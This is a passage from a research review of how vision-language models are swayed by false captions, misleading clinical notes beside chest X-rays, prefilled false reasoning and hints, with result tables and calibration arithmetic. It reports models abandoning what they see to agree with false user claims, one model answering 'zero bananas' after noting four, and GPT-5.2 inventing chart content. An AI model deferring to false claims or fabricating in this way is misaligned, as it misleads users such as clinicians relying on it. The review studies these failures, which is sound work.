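| Average of all 11 models | 51.8% | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average drop of 48.2%. Because every model started at 100%, this is both a relative loss and a loss in percentage points. In most other tests, the two figures differ. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 85.5% to 50.8% in the test by Deng and colleagues, a loss of 35 points, or 41% of its original accuracy.

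Using only questions that all the models answer correctly removes the hard ones, but it doesn't show how many answers would change after any follow-up message. Comparing the results with those from a neutral message, such as a request to answer again, would help separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of being challenged.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted arguments well but often gave in to plain insistence. The open 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table were instead most vulnerable to the logical argument. Perhaps the stronger models can check an argument about motion blur against the picture, but they can't check bare insistence and treat it more like an instruction. If so, many of GPT-4o's wrong answers come from obeying the user and are little evidence of how much it trusts text over images.

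The group sent messages about each question for up to four rounds and stopped once the model switched to the wrong answer, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall between rounds. The final scores therefore measure how many correct answers the model kept through every round, and can't show whether it would later have corrected itself.

### Wrong notes beside chest X-rays

Radiologists normally read an X-ray together with the reason for the examination, earlier images and earlier reports. A model used in a hospital may get the same material, some of it out of date or from the wrong patient. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when this material is wrong.

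They built 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the finding in the current image and chose a second finding that was plausible but wrong. The model had to pick one of 12 labels and answer with a single letter. It first saw the X-ray alone, then the same X-ray with one piece of reliable or misleading context:

- **Clinical indication:** the reason for the examination. The misleading version suggests the wrong finding.
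- **Earlier report:** the patient's own report, or the same report rewritten to suggest the wrong finding.
- **Preliminary note:** a draft reading of the current X-ray, based either on the real report or on a version rewritten to suggest the wrong finding.
- **Earlier X-ray:** an image of the same patient, or one from another patient who had the wrong finding.
- **Arrow on the current X-ray:** it points to the abnormality or somewhere else.

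The rewritten texts kept the other clinical details, such as location and severity, so they read like ordinary records.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models trained for medical images. They counted only the cases that a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone. The switch-to-wrong rate is the share of these cases that the model got wrong once the context was added. The context-aligned error rate is the share of those new errors that matched the finding that the misleading context suggested. The table gives averages over the ten models.

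| Context | Switch to wrong, reliable version | Switch to wrong, misleading version | New errors that match the misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The false preliminary notes did the most damage. The ten models gave a total of 570 correct answers from the X-rays alone. With a false note, 368 of these (65%) changed to the finding the note suggested.

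The reliable contexts also changed many correct answers, which puts some of the other results in perspective. Another patient's X-ray made models switch in 35.7% of cases, but an earlier X-ray of the right patient did so in 29.2%. Most of that effect therefore doesn't depend on the image being from the wrong person. (The reliable material can also differ from the current X-ray, because a patient's condition changes between examinations.)

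The models read the X-rays poorly even without misleading text. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing among 12 labels, to 35.8%. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, which almost any change in the input could alter.

A model with weak vision also has good reason to rely on the notes. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a false one, so if most notes are accurate, its best policy is to follow them. The test is good evidence that a false note can easily lead these models to a wrong diagnosis, but weaker evidence that they abandon something they can clearly see. The photograph questions that all the models answer correctly are a better test of that.

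Lee and colleagues emphasise that, pooled over all models, 74.6% of the new errors under misleading text matched the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% under misleading images and arrows. They suggest that text may steer models more strongly towards a particular answer, but note that the visual cues may also have been less specific. The models' low accuracy makes the second explanation likely. A model that can't recognise a finding in the current X-ray probably can't recognise one in another patient's X-ray either, so the second image can confuse it without suggesting a particular answer. A written note, by contrast, names or describes the finding.

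The results also depend on the prompt. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, a prompt that dealt with possible conflicts reduced the number of switches under misleading text.

### When it is reasonable to accept the caption

A model that follows a false caption may be following the user's apparent intent. People usually describe their own pictures accurately, and a statement followed by a question can look like a puzzle in which the reader should assume the statement is true.

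Zhao and colleagues recorded an example of this from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt was "This is an image with zero bananas", followed by a question about how many bananas were in the image. The model's reasoning included a statement that the picture clearly showed four. It then gave two possible answers, four based on the image or zero if the user's statement was treated as a premise. The reasoning concluded that the question was probably a test of logical consistency, and the model answered zero.

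The model recognized the bananas, so better vision wouldn't have prevented this error. But it doesn't always follow the caption over the image. In another example, the caption described two cats, but the picture showed one cat and its reflection in glass. Gemini's reasoning again mentioned a possible trick, but this time the model relied on the image and correctly answered one. These two examples can't show how often models treat captions as premises, and written reasoning may not reveal why a model chose its answer.

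Answering zero also probably doesn't help the user. If they mislabelled the picture, they need to know that it shows four bananas. They are unlikely to want a purely logical puzzle, since they would then have little reason to attach a photograph. The most useful answer would point out the conflict between the text and the picture, but it would earn no credit on a multiple-choice test.

The objection fits many of the open models' errors less well. For instance, ViGoRL-Spatial was asked whether some books or some shelves were closer to the camera, after a caption that falsely placed the shelves in front. Without mentioning the caption or any conflict, it wrote that the shelves took up more space in the foreground and gave coordinates for them, as if it had seen this in the picture. A model that was only accepting the caption for the sake of argument would not need to misdescribe the image.

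Some experiments leave less room for doubt about what the user wants:

- **A warning about the text.** Deng and colleagues told the models that the added text might be wrong, which makes it hard to read as a premise. Most of their models still lost a lot of accuracy. Hedges inside the caption, such as "But I could be wrong", serve a similar purpose.
- **Text that doesn't come from the user.** A brand name in a web page's HTML is part of the material to be examined. Molmo's fall from 87.4% to 41.4% on that task can't easily be explained as politeness towards the user.
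- **A claim in the thinking block.** As Lyu and colleagues argue, a prefilled claim doesn't carry the user's authority.

The option-redirecting texts by Le and colleagues help only partly. They never state the answer, so the model can't simply copy it from the prompt, but the model can still accept the description as true and reason from it. The persuasive messages by Zhang and colleagues are the most ambiguous, because the user tells the model which answer to give.

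A more direct test would borrow the comparison that Lyu and colleagues made with prefilled statements. Researchers could keep the false caption and give the correct evidence either as an image or as text. A model that accepts captions as premises should accept the false caption in both cases. If it rejected the caption only when the evidence was text, the premise explanation would be wrong for that model, and it would be more likely that the model doesn't use the image to check the claim.

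## Whether hedges, disclaimers and warnings restore accuracy

If a model follows a false caption because it treats the user's statements as reliable, a sign of doubt from the user should weaken the effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues followed the false caption with "But I could be wrong." In the thinking block, they followed the false sentence with "But I think" and let the model continue.

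Both additions raised accuracy. The closed models had lost less to begin with, and the additions often brought them close to base accuracy, although a gap remained. On the three broader benchmarks (MMBench, MME-RealWorld and V\*), accuracy rarely recovered fully. These results appear only as plots, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

The two additions probably work in different ways. "But I could be wrong" is a complete sentence that casts doubt on the caption. "But I think" is unfinished, and the natural way to finish it is with a different claim. Few sensible continuations of "there are five chairs. But I think" conclude that there are five chairs. Some of the gain in the thinking block may therefore come from grammar rather than doubt. In the text-only tests by Yang and colleagues, the added phrase was "But wait, let me think again", which doesn't need a contradiction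 to complete it, and accuracy recovered to about half its normal level at most.

A right answer after a disclaimer doesn't always mean the model checked the image. ViGoRL-Spatial had wrongly described some shelves as closer to the camera than some books. When the caption ended with "But I could be wrong," the model switched to the right answer, but its reasoning still described the shelves as closer. When a question has only two options, a model can get it right just by picking the one the doubtful caption doesn't support.

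Zhao and colleagues also report no test with a neutral sentence, such as a remark about the photograph's date, after the false one, so some of the gain from the disclaimer could come from the extra words between the false claim and the question.

### The same words after a correct statement

Correct captions and correct opening thoughts raised accuracy well above normal, but the added caveats removed part of that gain. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models are badly calibrated, meaning that their trust in the text doesn't match its reliability. They think the models follow whatever stands out in the text, whether that is the claim or the doubt about it.

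Even a well-calibrated reader would lose accuracy when a correct caption comes with a disclaimer. The reader doesn't know which captions are true, so a disclaimer has to lower its trust in all of them.

A small calculation shows how much. Suppose a question has two options, and that a reader who has only the image gives the correct one a probability of $p$. A caption then supports one of the options. Captions of this kind are right with probability $r$, and their mistakes have nothing to do with how hard the image is to read. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the correct option (its probability divided by that of the other option) become

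$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{1-r} \;\text{ after a correct caption,} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r} \;\text{ after a false one.}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary caption has a reliability of 0.9 and that adding "But I could be wrong" lowers it to 0.6. The ordinary caption then multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and the caption with the disclaimer by only 1.5. The table shows the probability an ideal reader assigns to the correct option.

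| Image alone | Correct caption | Correct caption with disclaimer | False caption with disclaimer | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.4% | 39.1% | 22.2% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 93.1% | 69.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 67.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 91.7% |

Suppose an image is hard to read and seems to favor the wrong option, giving the correct one a probability of only 30%. A correct caption would lead the reader to the right answer, but not if it came with a disclaimer. If the image instead gave the correct option a probability of 80%, a false caption would lead the reader to the wrong answer, and a disclaimer would prevent that error.

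More generally, the ideal reader follows a false caption only when $p$ is below $r$. The disclaimer therefore lets the reader correctly answer questions where $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. When the caption is correct, the disclaimer causes wrong answers on questions where $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A model that perceives images accurately should have more questions in the higher range, so disclaimers on false captions should help it more than disclaimers on correct captions hurt it.

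An ideal reader would be most accurate with a correct caption, followed by a correct caption with a disclaimer, no caption, a false caption with a disclaimer, and a false caption without one. The models' average results follow the same order. But a reader who trusts captions far too much would also produce this order, so the drop in accuracy when a disclaimer is added to a correct caption isn't evidence of either good or poor calibration.

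Cases where a model is nearly certain of what it sees are a better test. An ideal reader who is 99% sure of what the image shows would abandon that answer only for a caption that is right more than 99% of the time. The models that Lyu and colleagues tested fall well short of this standard, since they kept only about half of their near-certain answers after a false statement. However, those statements were prefilled thoughts without a disclaimer, and nobody has reported the same figure for captions with a disclaimer.

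The calculation also assumes that errors in the caption are independent of the model's errors in reading the image. If captions tend to be wrong about the same small or hidden objects that the model misreads, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than the table implies.

### An "I'm not sure" option

A disclaimer might make a model less certain without indicating which answer is right, and multiple-choice tests normally have no option for uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the disclaimer tests with their "I'm not sure" option and instructed the models to choose it when unsure. The disclaimers only slightly changed how often the open models chose it.

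The table gives averages over the five open models. The last column assumes that "I'm not sure" doesn't count as correct, so answers that are neither correct nor "I'm not sure" are wrong.

| Condition | Chose "I'm not sure" | Change in accuracy when the option was added | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 5.0% | −0.4 points | −4.6 points |
| False caption | 6.1% | −1.7 points | −4.3 points |
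| False caption with disclaimer | 7.4% | −1.7 points | −5.7 points |
| False thought | 4.0% | −2.1 points | −2.0 points |
| False thought with "But I think" | 5.0% | −3.4 points | −1.6 points |

The fall in accuracy isn't very informative, because a model can't score a point by abstaining. It matters more whether models abstained when they would otherwise have answered wrongly. They did so on a few questions, but on hardly any more with a false caption than without one, even though the false captions had produced many additional wrong answers. The models seem to have abstained mainly on questions they would have found hard even without a false caption.

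The averages combine models that responded very differently. With a disclaimer, SpaceR chose the option for 12.3% of questions, up from 6.7% without one, while VLAA-Thinker's rate fell from 5.3% to 3.8%. The rates also varied so much between benchmarks that small changes are weak evidence of an effect.

### Wording that makes a false claim sound checked

Lyu and colleagues changed the wording in the opposite direction, putting the same false statement at the start of the thinking block in three forms: as a bare sentence, after "Looking at the image," and after "The problem gives the following condition:". The table shows average recovery rates for the ten models on the capable questions among the 250 in each task.

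| | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 47.1% | 73.1% | 81.2% |
| "Looking at the image, …" | 34.4% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| "The problem gives the following condition: …" | 40.1% | 56.5% | 65.2% |

The phrase "Looking at the image" lowered recovery quite consistently. When the researchers doubled the number of questions, the phrase lowered recovery for nine of the ten models on photographs, nine on charts and all ten in mathematics. The two exceptions were small enough to be due to chance.

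One mathematics problem asks for $x$ when $2^8 = 4^x$. The false statement gives the exponent on the left as 10. Given the statement alone, MiMo-VL-7B repeated the false exponent but then used the 8 from the image and correctly answered 4. With "Looking at the image" added to the statement, it used $2^{10}$ and answered 5.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model is less inclined to check a claim when its reasoning already includes a phrase about having looked at the image. In the calculation above, the phrase makes the claim seem more reliable, so even an ideal reader might follow it more often. But a reader who can still see the image would do better to look again. The phrase replaces this check, which would have taken the model very little effort.

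Attributing the claim to the problem had much less consistent effects. On photographs it lowered recovery for six models and raised it for four:

| Photographs | Bare statement | "The problem gives the following condition: …" |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.5% | 19.6% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 47.5% | 18.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.3% | 75.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 16.9% | 54.5% |

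The large drops may be partly due to the models accepting a supposed condition as part of the problem. If a problem really stipulated that some shorts are blue, "blue" would be a defensible answer whatever the photograph showed. But the questions contain no such condition, and the models could have found this out by rereading them. Perhaps Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V did, but the recovery rates alone can't confirm it.

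### Telling the model to check

A check cue goes further than a disclaimer because it tells the model what to do about the doubt. Lyu and colleagues added "Let me check this condition against the image." after the bare statement. They tried it after true statements as well as false ones, to find out whether it made the models too suspicious. These are the averages for the ten models on the capable questions out of 500 per task:

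| | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a false statement, no cue | 46.0% | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| Recovery from a false statement, with cue | 55.4% | 81.7% | 84.2% |
| Still correct after a true statement, with cue | 98.1% | 90.2% | 92.3% |

On photographs, the cue raised recovery for all ten models, by 3 to 20 points, though the gains for MiMo-VL-7B and Qwen3.6-35B could be due to chance. Even with the cue, the models failed to recover on nearly half of the photograph questions, so they often didn't check successfully after writing that they would.

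Still, the cue seems to have worked better than the similar remark in the image-swap experiments by Shi and colleagues. The cue came right after a single false sentence and referred to it directly, whereas the remark followed a chain of reasoning that supported the old answer.

The cue helped some models and harmed others on charts and in mathematics. On charts, ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery rose from 44.8% to 71.9%, but Qwen3.6-35B's fell from 82.7% to 72.6%. In mathematics, GLM-4.1V-9B's recovery fell from 81.6% to 72.6%.

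Without the cue, the models score 100% on the capable set by definition, so it is again fairer to compare the results after true statements with those after the neutral sentence. After the neutral sentence, the models answered 94% to 96% of the set correctly.

Compared with the neutral sentence, the cue does no visible harm after true statements on photographs and little in mathematics. The harm is clearer on charts, where Qwen3.6-35B kept only 78.3% of its correct answers after the cue, compared with 98.9% after the neutral sentence. Kimi-VL kept 80.6%, compared with 94.8%.

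Lyu and colleagues describe this as over-correction, in which the cue makes a model second-guess valid steps. One of their examples shows a different problem. The task was to calculate a difference between chart values, and the inserted statement was true. Qwen3.6-35B correctly confirmed the statement against the chart, but then gave "True" as its final answer without calculating the difference. Adding an instruction to return to the question after the check might avoid such errors.

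### Warnings and stated reliability in text-only tests

The image studies provide little evidence about how much effect a warning should have, because "I could be wrong" doesn't correspond to an exact level of reliability. Deng and colleagues attached their warning about errors to every text, so they couldn't measure its effect. Two text-only studies provide better evidence.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models (2 to 4 billion parameters) four-option MMLU questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" They sampled hundreds of responses to each question, with and without the hint, and measured how far the hint shifted the log-odds of the suggested answer. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

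In one experiment, the prompt described an independent predictor that was right with a stated probability $r$ and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. The ideal shift follows from the same reasoning as in the two-option example:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

It is zero at 25%, where the predictor is no better than guessing, and negative below that.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Ideal shift | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
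|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Qwen responded almost ideally to a predictor described as 95% accurate, but it barely discounted unreliable ones. Both Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested answer even when the predictor was described as right 0% of the time, which should have ruled that answer out. They did use negative information when it was more direct. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

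This result is evidence of poor calibration because the prompt specifies how reliable the hints are and the ideal response is known. The experiments with correct captions couldn't provide such evidence. However, the result covers only two small models and hints about exam questions.

Guo and colleagues also tested an explicit warning. They put the hint in a passage presented as coming from an external question-and-answer page, then added the sentence "The retrieved excerpt is untrusted" and an instruction not to rely on its suggested answer.

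| Shift in log-odds | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor's hint | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog's hint | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor's hint | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog's hint | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning removed roughly half of each shift, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have shown no shift. The remaining shifts were still large. If a model would normally choose an answer half the time, a shift of 0.99 raises that to 73% and a shift of 2.06 raises it to 89%.

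Describing the source as "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" left a much smaller average shift, 0.44 in both models. This test used different questions and no retrieved passage, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the warning. The average also combines large shifts in both directions. The models rejected the suggestion in some responses because of the malicious intent and treated it as an instruction in others.

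The other text-only study seems to show the opposite. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked six larger models whether a software version satisfies a rule about permitted versions. For example, in Cargo, Rust's package manager, the rule ">1" means 2.0.0 or later, so it excludes version 1.0.5. Chen and Liu picked 61 questions that models often got wrong and added a weak hint that began "I think the answer is". The table shows accuracy in percent.

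| | No hint | Correct hint | Neutral hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 93 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 97 | 72 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 66 | 57 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 56 | 49 | 57 |

Chen and Liu conclude that models adopt correct hints and resist weak false ones. The two Claude models fit that description well. The evidence for the three GPT models is much weaker, because every question is yes-or-no and their scores with a hint are close to chance. GPT-5.1 did about as well with a false hint as with a correct one, so the content of the hint seems to have made little difference. Chen and Liu suggest that any hint may prompt some models to re-check their answer.

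The study also doesn't show that the hedge protected the models. It didn't test a confident version of the false hint, and each result comes from a single run in which one question is worth 1.6 points. The Claude models might have resisted a confident false hint just as well, because they could apply the version rules themselves.

That may also be why the two studies look so different. A larger model that can work out the answer can weigh it against the hint, whereas a small model that is unsure of an exam question has little else to rely on. A VLM given a clear photograph should likewise be able to weigh what it sees against the caption. Researchers could test this by giving captions a stated reliability, as Guo and colleagues did with their predictor, and varying how clearly the image shows the answer. If captions influenced the models equally at every stated reliability, better wording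 alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

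## How susceptibility varies across models and tasks

False captions and false reasoning steps reduce accuracy less in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in open models with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues, who made this comparison, attribute the difference to how developers currently train open models with reinforcement learning. The comparison can't establish that, because the two groups differ in much more than their training method. For example, the closed models are probably far larger, though their developers don't publish the sizes.

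The false reasoning test also differed between the two groups. The closed models received the false reasoning in the prompt, with an instruction to start from it. They may have followed it only because of that instruction, which would make them look less robust than they are. But these models also generate hidden reasoning before their visible response, so they may reach an answer before copying out the false sentence, which would make them look more robust. The caption test avoids this problem because both groups received the caption in the prompt.

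Another limit of both tests is that Zhao and colleagues calculated accuracy only from responses that contained an answer, and the closed models sometimes refused to answer or returned nothing. If a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 900 and is right on 720, its accuracy is 80% by this method but 72% if missing answers count as wrong. The group doesn't report how many responses it left out.

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with six open models on charts from scientific papers. They inserted two or three false claims into an otherwise accurate caption and asked the models to describe the chart. They also asked questions with false premises, such as one about a benchmark line that the chart didn't contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best resistance score, 0.91 out of 1. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model from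 Microsoft, scored 0.05.

The false claims hardly affected the overall quality scores of the descriptions. Phi-4 scored 62.2 out of 100 with the accurate caption and 61.7 with the altered one, and Gemma 3 27B did better with a partly false caption (70.9) than with none (60.9). Most of each caption was still true and helped the models write a complete description, so a general quality score can fail to show that a model repeats false claims.

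The two closed models also differed from each other. When Oamen and colleagues blurred a label that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, GPT-5.2 invented content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%.

The newest closed models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Lee and colleagues tested on chest X-rays. None of the studies covers the frontier models of late 2026.

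### Model size

Some open models are very robust to false statements in their thinking. Lyu and colleagues tested ten models, and the table shows how often each recovered. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 26B (4B) | 84.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
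| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30B (3B) | 64.7% | 80.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35B (3B) | 59.0% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 9B (all) | 57.8% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 7B (all) | 57.2% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35B (3B) | 54.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8B (all) | 46.0% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B (all) | 39.0% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 16B (3B) | 19.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
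| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 28B (3B) | 16.2% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

Size explains little of this variation. Gemma and ERNIE have almost the same number of parameters but are at opposite ends of the table, and the smallest model, MiMo, does slightly better on photographs than Qwen3.5-35B.

Within one model family, size matters more. Lyu and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models on 500 questions per task:

| Qwen3.5 model | Photographs: accuracy with nothing inserted | Photographs: recovery | Charts: recovery | Mathematics: recovery |
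|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 59.8% | 14.1% | 44.9% | 73.7% |
| 4B | 80.0% | 36.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% |
| 9B | 79.0% | 36.8% | 59.6% | 85.9% |
| 35B (3B used per token) | 78.6% | 50.4% | 77.8% | 92.3% |

The 4B model reads the photographs as well as the 35B model does but recovers much less often, so the ability to check a false statement keeps improving with size after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. The improvement isn't steady, since going from 4B to 9B made almost no difference on photographs or charts.

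The 35B model is hard to place on this scale. It has the most parameters, but it uses only 3 billion of them for each token, a third as many as the 9B model. Its better recovery could come from its total size, architecture or training, and four models aren't enough to separate these explanations. Its recovery rate on photographs was still 31.7 points higher when it had a written description instead of the image.

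### Why photographs are harder than charts and mathematics

Average recovery rises from 49.8% on photographs to 69.1% on charts and 77.6% on mathematics. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number conflicts with the printed evidence and leads to a less typical result, while a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one.

The conflict with printed evidence is probably the more important part of this explanation. Recovery was higher on chart questions that ask only for a single value (74.4%) than on those that take several steps (67.7%), even though single-value questions involve no calculation that could produce an odd result.

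The models recovered far more often on these single-value questions than on photographs, although the false sentence gives the wrong answer directly in both. This also counts against the explanation that models recover more often in mathematics and on charts because mathematics problems and most chart questions still leave them work to do, which gives them more chances to look at the image. Printed numbers seem to be easier to check than colours or materials, which fits the earlier result that most of the models did almost as well with a page image of a mathematics problem as with its text.

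The mathematics results may also overstate how well the models check images. The problems come from MATH, a public dataset, so a model could remember some of them from training and correct a false number without reading the image. Testing new problems would show how much this matters, but Lyu and colleagues don't do this.

Recovery also varied within each task, but by less. On photographs, average recovery was 51.7% for questions about colours, 46.8% for states such as open or closed, and 41.5% for materials. In mathematics, it ranged from 69.7% for number theory to 81.0% for algebra. Errors in number theory may be harder to notice because changing one whole number often produces another that looks plausible.

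### The same sentence in the prompt or in the thinking

Lyu and colleagues also moved the false sentence from the start of the thinking block to the end of the user's prompt. The table shows the change in recovery, in percent, on the capable questions out of the 250 in each task.

| Model | Photographs: thinking → prompt | Charts: thinking → prompt | Mathematics: thinking → prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
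| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6 → 37.4 | 98.7 → 86.8 | 99.6 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.6 → 33.7 | 85.2 → 89.3 | 93.5 → 97.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.3 → 38.0 | 80.8 → 88.6 | 81.6 → 91.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.5 → 68.0 | 83.3 → 88.7 | 84.6 → 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.3 → 69.7 | 82.4 → 82.9 | 92.9 → 91.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2 → 24.1 | 59.5 → 93.1 | 73.9 → 95.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 47.5 → 51.0 | 91.3 → 92.8 | 71.3 → 94.4 |
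| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5 → 68.0 | 61.9 → 86.0 | 87.9 → 92.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 16.9 → 63.5 | 44.2 → 92.5 | 67.6 → 92.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1 → 61.9 | 44.0 → 94.8 | 59.1 → 91.6 |
| **Average** | **47.1 → 51.5** | **73.1 → 89.5** | **81.2 → 88.5** |

On photographs, the average rejection rate hardly changes when a false statement comes from the user instead of appearing in the model's own thinking, but individual models' rates change by up to 47 points in either direction. Kimi-VL and ERNIE are the worst at rejecting a false statement in their own thinking but reject most of the same statements when a user makes them. Gemma does the opposite, and in mathematics it goes from the best of the ten models to the worst when the statement comes from the user.

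Lyu and colleagues conclude that trusting one's own thinking is different from complying with a user. Some of Gemma's losses may therefore be cases where it accepts the user's sentence as a premise. If a page says that a set contains the integers up to 100 and the user gives a different upper limit, a model could reasonably treat the user's sentence as a correction. They didn't test a true or neutral sentence in the prompt, which would have helped separate the effect of the false content from the effect of adding any sentence just before the answer.

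The ranking of models by susceptibility changes much less between tasks than between placements of the false sentence. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the false sentence is in the thinking, the models' ranking on photographs has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with their ranking on charts and 0.7 with their ranking in mathematics. On photographs, the correlation between the rankings with the sentence in the thinking and in the prompt is about −0.4, which for ten models is compatible with no relationship.

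Which model is more robust therefore depends on where the false text will come from. A company whose customers write inaccurate captions would do better with Kimi-VL than with Gemma by these figures, even though Gemma is much better at rejecting a false statement in its own thinking. (Yang and colleagues found a similar split with harmful requests to text-only models.)

### Choosing an answer or drawing a box

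Which models are most susceptible can also change with the type of answer required. In the multiple-choice tests by Zhao and colleagues, false reasoning cut the probability that VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 assigned to the correct option to nearly zero, while SpaceR's stayed relatively high. On the box-drawing task, however, SpaceR was the most vulnerable of the three.

That task uses RefCOCOg, whose test set has 9,602 descriptions of objects in 2,600 images. The first column of figures shows how often, with nothing inserted, a model's box overlapped the correct one by at least half. The other two columns show the change in average overlap, measured from 0 to 1, with the relative change in brackets. The group tested false reasoning only on models trained to write a thinking block.

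| Model | Correct boxes with nothing inserted | False caption | False reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova (from InternVL3-8B) | 89.7% | −0.020 (−2%) | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | −0.049 (−6%) | – |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | −0.045 (−6%) | −0.173 (−22%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.7% | −0.139 (−20%) | – |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | −0.268 (−39%) | −0.548 (−80%) |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | −0.065 (−13%) | −0.056 (−11%) |
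| Video-R1 | 49.7% | −0.232 (−52%) | −0.087 (−19%) |

SpaceR may do well on multiple-choice questions because the letter it picks need not follow from its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that its answers often contradicted its reasoning. It is less clear why SpaceR loses 80% of its overlap here, since the test had no neutral sentence for comparison.

Results varied with placement on this task too. VLAA-Thinker lost more from false reasoning than from a false caption, while Video-R1 lost more from the caption. But the two conditions also differed in wording. The caption only described the image as featuring an object on one side, whereas the false reasoning included an instruction to focus on that side. The test by Lyu and colleagues is better evidence about placement because it kept the sentence the same.

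### Slow and fast reasoning

A model that reasons at length has more time to notice a false statement, but also more time to build on it. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Slower Isn't Truer*, argue that the second effect is stronger. They collected 5,000 images, most of them misleading in some way, such as optical illusions, manipulated photographs and wall paintings that look three-dimensional. For each image, annotators wrote three multiple-choice questions:

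- **Level 1** asks about something basic, such as how many people are in the picture.
- **Level 2** includes a misleading cue. One question asks how far the sun is from a person's foot.
- **Level 3** starts with plausible statements that build up a false story. For a picture of a man beside painted monsters, the question discusses how hosts prepare for guests and then asks whether he invited the monsters to visit.

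Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 81.9% at level 1 to 55.4% at level 2 and 45.0% at level 3. The three levels use different questions, so part of the fall may be due to harder questions rather than the misleading text.

To compare reasoning models with ordinary chat models, Fang and colleagues measured how clearly a model prefers the correct option. A model gives each option $o$ a score $\ell(o)$ before it answers. With $o^*$ as the correct option, the measure is

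$$A = \frac{\ell(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} \ell(o)}{\max_o \ell(o) - \min_o \ell(o)}$$

$A$ is positive when the correct option has the highest score and negative when another option does. In an invented example, the correct option scores 8 at level 1, the best wrong option scores 4 and the lowest option scores 0, so $A$ is 0.5. At level 2, the same three options score 3, 6 and 1, so $A$ falls by 1.1 to −0.6.

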